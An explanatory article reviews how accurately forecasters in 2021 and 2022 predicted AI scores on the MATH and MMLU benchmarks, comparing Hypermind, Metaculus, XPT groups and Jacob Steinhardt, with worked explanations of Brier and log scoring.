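# Forecasts of AI benchmark progress made in 2021 and 2022: what everyone missed, and who was still more accurate

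## The benchmarks, the forecasters and the difference between a lean and discrimination

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. In 2021 and 2022, several groups forecast how high the best scores on a few benchmarks would rise over the following years. Some forecasters were competing for prize money, some had long records of accurate predictions about world affairs, and some worked on AI. Most expected less progress than occurred, though some groups were much more accurate than others.

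The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared two of these groups. By 2025, four of its AI questions had been resolved, three about benchmark scores and one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proven generalists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% from the AI experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both figures were too low, but the experts' was two and a half times the generalists'. That gap may reflect skill, if the experts knew which tests AI would soon do well on. But someone who simply expected everything in AI to move fast would have had the same record without knowing anything about any particular test.

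### Three tests

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble plus three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he could pick. Two yellows make one pair, and any two of the four colors make six more, so the answer is 7. A program checks only the final answer against the key and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The problems are not multiple choice, so guessing scores almost nothing.

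Language models of early 2021 got between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time Olympiad gold medalist got 18. The researchers estimated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, had 175 billion, nearly 24 orders of magnitude fewer. They concluded that large gains would probably take new algorithms. A forecaster who read the paper in 2021 had decent grounds for predicting low scores.

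*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free material online. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. One high-school item is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). A medical item describes a patient with abnormal blood tests after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker has to name the damaged vessel responsible. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and a smaller model tuned for question answering scored 48.9%. The expert score of 89.8% is partly guesswork, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find them and made an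 educated guess where they could not.

The third test, QuALITY, measures reading comprehension. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read whole stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and write four-option questions about them. One question on a story is "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The right answer is being lost and alone, and the other options are being disappointed, losing his mind and living forever. The team also gave the questions to people who had only 45 seconds to look through the text, to find out which ones a quick search could answer. Most of those people answered wrongly on half of the questions. The best model got 55.4% overall, and readers without a time limit got 93.5%.

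When each benchmark was published, the best model scored more than 90 points below the maximum on MATH, but only about 40 points below an expert on MMLU and a careful reader on QuALITY. A ten-point forecasting error therefore doesn't mean the same thing on each test, which is one reason to compare forecasts by their probabilities rather than by points.

### The best score by anyone

Forecasters predicted the state of the art, meaning the highest score reported for any model by a given date. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the rules that the forecasting platforms Hypermind and Metaculus used for MATH. The deadline was 30 June of each year. A model could write out intermediate steps and train on anything except the test questions. Unreleased models counted if the score appeared in a paper or an official announcement from the lab. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor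 who co-wrote the papers that introduced MATH and MMLU, would settle doubtful cases on MATH.

A benchmark record never falls, and a single paper can raise it by forty points, as Google's Minerva paper did for MATH in mid-2022. If no lab runs the test and publishes the result, the record stays the same. Steinhardt counted six record-setting language-model papers since the start of 2019 and calculated an 18% chance that the next year would have none.

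A question's exact rules matter too. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a reader pointed to a new MATH score of 84.3% from GPT-4 with a tool for running code, and asked why it shouldn't count. Another answered that a note on an earlier Metaculus question had excluded calculators since the beginning of 2022, because a short script can try a thousand candidate answers until one works. In the same thread, a forecaster mentioned staying out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did, which would have made it possible to be right without foresight.

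### Four kinds of forecaster

The earliest of these forecasts came from a contest that Steinhardt's research group commissioned in August 2021 on Hypermind, which pays people for accurate predictions. Anyone could sign up. Steinhardt at one point calls the entrants superforecasters, but the word usually has a narrower sense. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, uses it only for people with a record of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, on shorter-run questions mostly about geopolitics and economics. Eighty of the XPT's 169 participants met that definition. Hadshar adds that there was little evidence that their advantage carries over to technical fields like AI.

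The other 89 participants were experts in several fields, but few were experts in AI. Only five to nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. The median of five answers can shift a long way if one person changes theirs.

Metaculus is a public forecasting site. Its headline number, the community prediction, is a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. The forecasters on a question can be fairly few. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) drew 76, and *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (Metaculus, 2022) drew 60.

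A group's median forecast has an advantage over one person's forecast that doesn't come from knowing more about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of XPT participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individuals. So a crowd's median can be fairly compared only with another group's median. The groups were also not fully independent. At least one person forecast both on Hypermind and in the XPT, and some XPT participants cited Steinhardt's blog in their written arguments.

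### Reading a forecast and scoring it

For a benchmark score, a forecaster gives a probability distribution. In July 2022 Steinhardt published one for the MATH record in June 2023. His median was 73%, and he gave a 10% chance to a record below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. The actual record was 69.6%. This was his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a result that low or lower.

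A result should land above a forecaster's 95th percentile on about one question in twenty. If this happens much more often, the forecaster's distributions are too low or too narrow. But misses on related questions can share a cause. In June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of it with further training on mathematics held the record on MATH, so a forecaster who underrated GPT-4 could miss on both benchmarks.

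The date of a forecast matters as much as its distance from the result. The community median on Barnett's question is 95%, close to the result of 94.8%, but the question stayed open until January 1, 2025, by which time forecasters could look up the record.

Scores boil all this down to one number. For a yes/no question, such as whether the MATH record will pass 80% by some date, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, put its main virtue in the fact that it is strictly proper: a forecaster does best on average by reporting what they believe. This takes one line to check. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a score of

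q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and that is smallest when p = q.

Averaging the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcomes lacks this property. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% gives the actual outcome an average probability of 0.72 across the six possible rolls, while one who says 5% without believing it averages 0.80. The XPT averages of 9.7% and 24.6% are of this kind. They are easy to understand, but a group could have raised its figure just by overstating its confidence in fast progress.

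The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so 0 is perfect and everything else is negative. (For numeric questions, Metaculus instead uses the height of the probability curve at the result.) The log score penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets −4.6, and one who says 99.9% gets −6.9. Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar flare forecasts in which the Korean space weather agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, by 0.184 to 0.193. On the log score, the Korean forecasts got negative infinity because they had given zero probability to something that then happened. The choice of score can matter a lot for benchmark results that landed far out in the tails.

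### Six questions, three forecasters

Suppose A, B and C each face six yes/no questions about whether AI will pass some mark. A says 20% to every one. B says 40% to every one. C says 40% to those that will in fact happen and 10% to those that won't. Their average Brier scores depend on how the world turns out:

| Forecaster | All six happen | One of the six happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.140 |
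| B | 0.36 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.068 |

If all six happen, even B and C score 60 points less on each than a forecaster who was certain. Those 60 points are the three forecasters' shared error, which reflects how surprising the events were and has no bearing on who forecast better. Metaculus's Peer score removes much of this error. It is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the same question, times 100. Here A would get −69, and B and C would still tie, at +35 each.

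B's advantage over A comes from a lean, a tendency to expect faster progress than another forecaster on every question alike. If k of the events occur, the squared errors total 0.24 + 0.60k for A and 0.96 + 0.20k for B, so B is more accurate if at least two events occur and less accurate otherwise. This advantage doesn't depend on B knowing anything about individual questions.

C has discrimination, the ability to give higher forecasts to the questions that move far and lower ones to those that don't. Raising every forecast can't produce it. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the standard curve for measuring discrimination stays the same under any change that preserves the forecasts' order. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Someone who gives every question the true overall frequency of events will be well calibrated but have zero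 discrimination. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, a 2026 paper on classifiers, uses that case to show why one Brier score isn't enough.

Yates proposed a way of splitting the Brier score in 1982 that puts numbers on this, and Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, applies it to Champions League matches. One ingredient is the bias, the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. Another is the gap, b, between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for those that didn't. For forecasters as simple as A, B and C the formula shrinks to

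Brier score = (1 − b)² × v + bias²,

where v is the variance of the outcomes. With one event in six, v is 0.139. A and B both have b = 0 and pay that in full, and B pays another 0.054 for a bias of 23 points. C has b = 0.30, which cuts the 0.139 to 0.068, and a bias too small to matter. B's lean relative to A is the difference between their biases, 20 points, and it stays at 20 however the questions turn out.

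When all six events happen, v is zero and b is undefined, because there are no non-events to average over. The whole score is then bias, so it can't reflect discrimination even if C has plenty. The four AI outcomes in the XPT come close to this case, because AI went further on all of them than either group had thought likely. The experts' extra 15 points could come from a lean like B's or knowledge like C's. A general lean towards fast progress is still a view about AI, and it was the better one to hold on these four questions. But that single view could account for all four results, which makes them much weaker evidence of skill than four independent successes would be.

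## The 2021 Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's group opened its contest in August 2021 and took forecasts until the end of September. Entrants predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack. In Something Something v2, a model has to name the action in short videos of people handling everyday objects. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. An attacker changes the pixels slightly to fool the model, and the score is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly. Two more questions were about the computing power that countries and organizations would use.

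Each of the six questions had a prize pool of $5,000, split over the four dates. The total prize money across all six questions rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and they entered a full probability distribution for each date. Hypermind typically pays its forecasters by a proper scoring rule.

According to the rules quoted in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a model could not hold the MMLU record if its developers had trained it specifically on MMLU data.

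### The results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Place in the crowd's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Far above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | High, but inside the interval |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Low, but inside the interval |

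The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest opened. The crowd expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. Planned Obsolescence, a blog that reviewed these forecasts in 2023, noted that the crowd had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

How much the crowd underestimated progress on MMLU depends on the starting score. Planned Obsolescence counts from GPT-3's score of 44%, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest, gave the record at the time as 49.8%. Measured from that record, the crowd expected a gain of 7 points and the actual gain was 18, nearly two and a half times as much. Measured from 44%, the actual gain was less than twice what the crowd expected.

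If the crowd's 90% intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more results would have fallen outside them about 5% of the time. That alone wouldn't prove much, and the results weren't fully independent, because MATH and MMLU both test language models. The MATH result is stronger evidence that something was wrong with the forecast, because it was so far from anything the crowd thought likely.

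On CIFAR-10 the crowd was too optimistic, so it did not simply underestimate all progress in AI.

### A record on the last day

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it by further training PaLM, an existing general-purpose model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The usual programs for cleaning web text often remove mathematical notation, so the team processed the web pages in a way that kept it.

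In the test, Minerva was given four worked examples and then wrote out a solution to each new problem. One problem was to find where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. Minerva worked out the equation, y = 4x − 10, and substituted x = 0 to get the right answer, −10.

The largest Minerva model scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem. The team then had it write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong answers split the vote. If a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, the correct answer will usually win.

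Minerva had no calculator or other outside tool, so the later dispute over whether such tools should count doesn't affect its score. Scores on MATH depend only on the final answer, so a model can get credit for bad reasoning. *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022) found that this happened in fewer than 8% of cases for a middle-sized version of the model, which is far too few to explain a gap of 38 points.

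Google announced the result on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The previous published record was 6.9%. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was the contest's worst miss, but if Google had waited a day, it would have been only about 6 points too high.

The old record was also lower than what existing models could score. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model already available to the public, and it scored 19.1%. PaLM without the extra mathematical training scored 8.8%. The publication date alone changed the record by 43 points.

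Even if the result had come a day later, the crowd would still have missed in June 2023, for which it had forecast 21%. The MMLU result would have been the same, because a different model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, held that record.

The paper that introduced MATH gave forecasters in 2021 evidence both for and against a result like Minerva's. Hendrycks and colleagues found that extra training on mathematics let a small model match one 130 times its size, which was a good reason to expect gains from a larger effort of the same kind. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering, but Minerva wrote out its steps and did far better on MATH than any earlier model.

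A 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva, about a third the size of GPT-3, scored 43.4% with voting. On the trend in the MATH paper, reaching 40% would have required 10^35 parameters.

A reader of the 2022 results suggested that a better starting point was how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after they were published. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people had tried their models on MATH by 2021, so there was a case for a very wide distribution. The reader thought that even a score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight. It is also impossible to tell from one example how often such jumps happen. Still, the rise on LAMBADA was almost the same size as the one on MATH, and it had been reported before the contest opened.

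### The 2021 path to 2025

The crowd forecast that the MATH record would be 21% in June 2023, 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025. Soon after June 2022, Steinhardt compared the forecasts for that month with the results. The comparison below covers all four dates, but it is a reconstruction, not an official scoring by Steinhardt or Hypermind. The 2023 figure is the result on Metaculus. The later figures are based on Barnett's question, which resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025. Because a record can't fall, it was at most 94.8% in June 2024 and at least 94.8% in June 2025.

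| End of June | Forecast made in 2021 | Best eligible score | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 49 |
| 2024 | 31% | 69.6% to 94.8% | 39 to 64 |
| 2025 | 52% | 94.8% or more | 43 to 48 |

Only Barnett's question had a note excluding calculators, so these scores hold under the stricter reading of the rules. Allowing tools would make the forecasts look worse, because GPT-4 reached 84.3% in August 2023 by running code. Counting that score would raise the smallest possible miss for 2024 from 39 points to 53.

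Much of the crowd's error came from the jump in the first year. Between June 2022 and June 2025, the crowd expected the record to gain 39 points, and it gained at least 44. By this measure, the crowd was nearly right about the pace of the last three years.

Comparing the gains in percentage points makes the crowd look too accurate, because a point near the top of the scale removes a larger share of a model's remaining errors than one near the bottom. The rise the crowd forecast, from 12.7% to 52%, would have removed 45% of a model's errors, while the actual rise, from 50.3% to 94.8%, removed about 90%. So the crowd also underestimated the later progress, though by less than it underestimated the first year's.

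Even so, the forecast for 2025 looked bold in 2021. Steinhardt called it a big update and calculated that the same trend would bring the record to 80% by about 2028. The record was well past 80% by the end of 2024.

### The cap on width and the small prizes

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution entrants could submit. Lifland complained during the contest that the limits seemed arbitrary, differed from question to question, and made his forecasts and the crowd's narrower than they should have been. Another participant later remembered the same problem. If people had to submit narrower distributions than they believed in, a result outside the 90% interval is weaker evidence of poor judgment.

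Lifland's account suggests that the cap mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. He estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if he could have chosen any width. On MATH he hadn't used the full width allowed. He would have liked to add a separate chance of much higher scores to his main forecast, which Metaculus allowed and Hypermind didn't, but he thought it 90% likely that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap also can't explain the crowd's central estimates. A wider distribution around 12.7% would have given more probability to 50%, but its middle would still have been 38 points too low.

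One participant also complained that the software showed the current record next to the question and so probably pulled uninformed entrants' forecasts down towards it. This may have happened to some extent, but the effect can't have been overwhelming, since the crowd expected the MATH record to grow more than sevenfold by 2025 and its forecast for CIFAR-10 was too high.

The prizes were small. Steinhardt calculated that the average entrant stood to earn about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each date. If Hypermind divided the $3,000 for 2022 equally among the six questions, the average payout for June 2022 was only $7 or $8 per question, too little to pay for much research. Entrants were also competing for a fixed amount of prize money, so sharing a good argument publicly helped rivals. Lifland pointed out this problem but still posted his reasoning.

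The miss is hard to blame on lack of effort. Lifland is an experienced forecaster, and he wrote up his forecasts at some length. Steinhardt called him a superforecaster, though Lifland declined the title. He thought the crowd expected too much progress by 2025 on both MATH and MMLU, and MATH looked to him like an extremely challenging dataset. He forecast slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of AI. This may have helped him on CIFAR-10, but it didn't help on MATH, where he later called his forecast quite poor.

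Steinhardt also bought a forecast of the 2026 MATH record from a group called Samotsvety, which he chose for its track record and interest in AI. He paid about $2,500, a high hourly rate. The group used a different program, Elicit, which put no limits on the distribution. Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 was at about the group's 75th percentile for 2026, so the group gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a higher score by then. The record passed 50.3% within a year of Minerva. The contest's small prizes and its cap on the distribution therefore can't explain the group's low forecast.

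The Hypermind crowd had put its central estimate for June 2025 at 52%, so it gave roughly even odds to a score that Samotsvety considered fairly unlikely even for 2026. Samotsvety had better pay and better software, but it missed by more than the crowd did on MATH. This is only one question and one paid team, so it doesn't show that effort is useless.

### What AI researchers would have said

Steinhardt argued in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the crowd, because the crowd had expected faster progress than he had, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

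There is good evidence that the crowd was more accurate than Steinhardt. In August 2021, long before any results, he wrote that the crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH surprised him and that his own range might not have included 50%. The crowd's forecasts for MMLU were also higher than he would have expected. He gave no distribution of his own, so nobody can score him.

The evidence for his comparison with other researchers is much weaker, consisting of recollections from people around one laboratory. Steinhardt described himself as somewhat more aggressive in his predictions than the median researcher, and some of his students said he was much more aggressive. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Planned Obsolescence looked for similar advance predictions by other researchers and found none.

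The closest thing to a written prediction is the extrapolation from model size in the MATH paper. But it assumed no new methods, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't estimate when any might arrive. Steinhardt also co-wrote the paper, so it can't count as independent support for his view of the field. People who set out to build a hard test may also be more inclined than others in the field to think it will stay hard.

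Two surveys of machine-learning researchers, run by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts in 2016 and 2022, offer some indirect support. According to Planned Obsolescence, the researchers in the first survey expected language abilities to arrive later than they did, but were too optimistic about games and robotics. Those surveyed in mid-2022 thought it would take years for AI to write an essay for a high-school history class, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do within months. Many researchers therefore underrated language models, but the surveys can't show whether they were further off than the Hypermind crowd, because the surveys had no questions about MATH or MMLU and the crowd didn't forecast essays.

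The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. This doesn't refute Steinhardt's claim about 2021, because the experts were few and may not have been typical researchers, and everyone could read about Minerva by the end of the tournament.

The tournament changed his mind about experts, though. In 2023 he wrote that his earlier impression had come from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's experts had made formal forecasts with some money at stake. He suspected that they did better partly because they took more care, and partly because experts who volunteer forecasts tend to be more accurate. His 2022 argument had compared researchers' casual remarks with the crowd's paid forecasts. The same researchers might have given higher numbers in 2021 if someone had asked them for a probability distribution and offered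 to pay for accuracy.

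## The mid-2022 forecasts for June 2023

By July 2022, Minerva had raised the MATH record to 50.3%, and forecasters knew how badly the 2021 contest had underestimated progress. Steinhardt, who had underestimated it too, spent an hour with his research group collecting arguments and past scores. On July 17 he published his own predictions of what the MATH and MMLU records would be on June 30, 2023. Metaculus and Hypermind were forecasting the same two numbers. The medians below come from his *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, and each is shown with its distance from the result in points.

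| Forecaster | MATH median | Distance | MMLU median | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | +3.4 | 82% | −4.4 |
| Metaculus | 74% | +4.4 | Close to 82% | About −4 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | −5.5 | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| Actual result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

GPT-4 alone raised the MMLU record by 11 points. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 75.2% as the best earlier score.

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He concluded that he was well calibrated, but two questions are very little evidence for that. Both results fell in the middle half of his distributions, which would happen more often to a forecaster whose distributions were much too wide than to a well-calibrated one.

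Metaculus expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt did. He judged its forecast a little better than his, because he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH. The two forecasts weren't independent, though. His own arguments had led him to a median of 71% on MATH, which was closer to the result, but he raised it to 73% after seeing the Metaculus median.

### What changed after Minerva

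The Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for the MATH record in June 2023 was 49 points too low. Its median forecast in July 2022 for the same date was 5.5 points too low. The shorter time span explains some of the improvement, but probably not much, since the crowd's 2021 forecast for June 2022 was also made less than a year ahead and missed by 38 points.

The main difference from 2021 was that forecasters now knew about Minerva. A prediction of no progress beyond its score of 50.3% would have been 19 points too low, half the crowd's error the year before.

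On MATH, the three forecasts no longer missed in the same direction. Steinhardt and Metaculus were slightly too high, and Hypermind was slightly too low. On MMLU, all three were too low by at least about 4 points. Hypermind was too low by about 14, a larger error than its MMLU error for June 2022, so its forecasters had corrected their view of MATH but not of MMLU.

### The 78.2% that didn't count

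*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported the 69.6% result on MATH only as a baseline. The team trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text, had it write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and, like Minerva's developers, took the most common answer to each.

Their own method got 78.2%. They paid people to mark individual steps of 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or neutral, and trained a second model to predict those marks. For each test problem, they chose the solution that the second model gave the highest probability of being correct at every step.

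The marked solutions included solutions to 4,500 problems from the MATH test set. Lightman and colleagues kept the other 500 test problems for measuring the score. The forecasting rules prohibited this use of test problems, so the 78.2% score was ineligible.

If it had counted, Steinhardt's median would have been 5 points too low, Metaculus's 4 and Hypermind's 14. The pattern would have been almost the same as on MMLU, where all three forecasts were too low and Hypermind's was much further off than the others. So the shared error on MATH disappeared partly because of a rule about training data. Steinhardt had admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to forecast a question he would also resolve, but here the rule left him little choice about how to resolve it.

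The small number of test problems also limits how finely anyone can rank these forecasts. A score of about 70% on 500 problems estimates the score on the whole test with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so the one-point difference between Steinhardt's median and Metaculus's is too small to show which was more accurate.

### Hypermind's two results

Hypermind had the least accurate median on MATH as well as on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt still thought its MATH forecast was better than his own, because its distribution was narrower and the result fell inside it. A narrower distribution puts more probability near its center, so it gets a better score when the result is reasonably close to that center.

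Suppose that all the forecasts were bell curves. Standard deviations of 14 points on MATH and 9 on MMLU roughly match the percentiles Steinhardt published. If Hypermind's standard deviation were 7 on both, a figure chosen purely for illustration, Hypermind would win on MATH, where its curve would be one and a half times as high as his at the actual result. It would lose by much more on MMLU, where its curve would be only a fifth as high as his.

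A general expectation of slow progress can make the same group better on one test and worse on the other. Hypermind's median was 8.9 points below Steinhardt's on MATH and 9.5 points below it on MMLU. Subtracting nine points from both of Steinhardt's forecasts gives 64% and 73%, almost exactly Hypermind's numbers. Forecasting lower did little harm to Hypermind's accuracy on MATH, where the result fell between the two medians, but hurt it much more on MMLU, where the result was above both.

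The gains each forecaster expected show more directly whether either could tell the two tests apart. These gains are measured from the July 2022 records of 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU.

| | MATH gain | MMLU gain | Share of MATH errors removed | Share of MMLU errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 22.7 points | 14.5 points | 46% | 45% |
| Hypermind | 13.8 points | 5.0 points | 28% | 15% |
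| What happened | 19.3 points | 18.9 points | 39% | 58% |

Both forecasters expected MATH to gain eight or nine percentage points more than MMLU, but the two gains were almost equal. On this measure, neither forecaster predicted how the benchmarks would compare, and the two differed only in how much progress they expected overall. Measured by the share of errors removed, MMLU improved more than MATH. Steinhardt had expected them to improve equally, and Hypermind had expected MMLU to improve less. Hypermind may therefore have misjudged MMLU in particular, as well as expecting slow progress in general.

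There was a public argument at the time that Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low. Steinhardt made it in his July post, and Hypermind kept taking forecasts until August 14. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Google's Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, scoring 75.0% on them to Chinchilla's 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model as good as Minerva on those subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would score

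67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

Nobody had yet combined the two models' strengths, and Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would within the year. Even so, Hypermind's median was below what published methods could plausibly reach, with almost a year to go. The extra four weeks and the public warning don't seem to have helped much, since the eventual result was still far outside Hypermind's distribution when its forecasts closed.

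However, the MMLU record was still 75.2% just before OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Hypermind's median was then off by about 3 points and Steinhardt's by about 7. The accuracy ranking on MMLU therefore depended on one release, GPT-4, which was also used to set the MATH record.

Some of Hypermind's forecasts may also have been out of date. A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 post asked whether they included predictions from 2021 that nobody had updated. On MATH, old predictions can't have had much weight, because the median for June 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1%. They could have mattered more on MMLU, where no result as surprising as Minerva's had given people a reason to revise their forecasts.

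At least one participant who already knew GPT-4's score entered both Hypermind and the XPT but stayed out of the MMLU question. One reader argued that this was unnecessary because inside information makes a prediction market more accurate. Another replied that people who test unreleased models have promised to keep the results secret. The participant's absence made the contest a better comparison of forecasting skill.

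### Steinhardt's reasons

Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so in 2023 he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had listed several ways a new model might improve on Minerva and guessed how many points each might add. The last column of the table below gives his later estimates of what each contributed.

| Possible improvement | Guess in July 2022 | What happened by June 2023 |
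|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among answers | 8 points, possibly 25 | It added 8.6 points, but the score was ineligible |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 | The new model had less of it than Minerva: −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between a model's size and its training text | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
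| A larger model | About 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |

He had thought a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine and 21 points fairly plausible. The actual gain was 19.

He based his highest guess, 25 points for a better way to choose answers, on the Minerva paper. A mid-sized Minerva model produced at least one sound solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, but voting, which picks the most common answer, was right on only 43%. Lightman and colleagues gained about a third of those 25 points with their second model.

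Steinhardt had mostly expected step-by-step reasoning to improve through better instructions to a finished model. Lightman and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, kept the ones with correct answers, and trained the model on them. They did this only to get a tidy format with one step per line, but Steinhardt suspected that it also made the model more accurate, because a similar procedure had raised another model's score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%.

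He had overlooked that larger models usually get more training text, which improves them further, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. Minerva was trained further on 26 billion tokens of technical text, while Lightman and colleagues used only 1.5 billion, though they filtered theirs more carefully.

The audit is more convincing about which changes happened than about how much they mattered, because the estimates in the last column are mostly guesses. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or how it put together the training data, so Steinhardt couldn't measure what either contributed. He chose numbers that added up to 18 points, roughly the total he was trying to explain.

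He correctly predicted that gains on MMLU would come from general improvements to language models and not from work aimed at the test. GPT-4 set the record with five example questions in its prompt and no special training for MMLU. His more specific suggestions did less well. For the record score, GPT-4 used neither step-by-step reasoning nor a system for looking up facts (he had given the latter only a 20% chance). Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much extra mathematics was in its training data.

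His list of specific improvements would have raised his MMLU forecast from the hypothetical starting point of 74.2% to only 79.2%, which was too low. He also extrapolated from the historical trend of about 1.2 points a month. Assuming that progress would slow to three-quarters of that rate, he added 10.8 points to 74.2% and got 85%, much closer to the eventual 86.4%. His final median of 82% was a compromise between the two methods, with some allowance for the chance that no important new model would appear.

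The record on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, which would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. Steinhardt saw that progress on other benchmarks usually slowed after a sudden jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and got 71%. His other method, a list of improvements, also gave 71%. The assumed slowdown was a judgment call, but without it the trend would have been 15 points too high.

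### The provisional ranking

In 2023, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind had forecast the June 2023 records, but the XPT's questions were about 2024 and 2030, so he had no results to score its participants against.

He used Metaculus's forecast for June 2024 as a stand-in. On August 2, 2023, its medians were 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. For each XPT group, he found the score that the group had given a 5% chance of being exceeded, and checked the probability of a higher score in the Metaculus forecast. He did the same for his own 2022 forecast of the 2024 MATH record.

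| Forecast made in 2022 | Chance of exceeding its 95th percentile on MATH, according to Metaculus | The same on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No forecast given |

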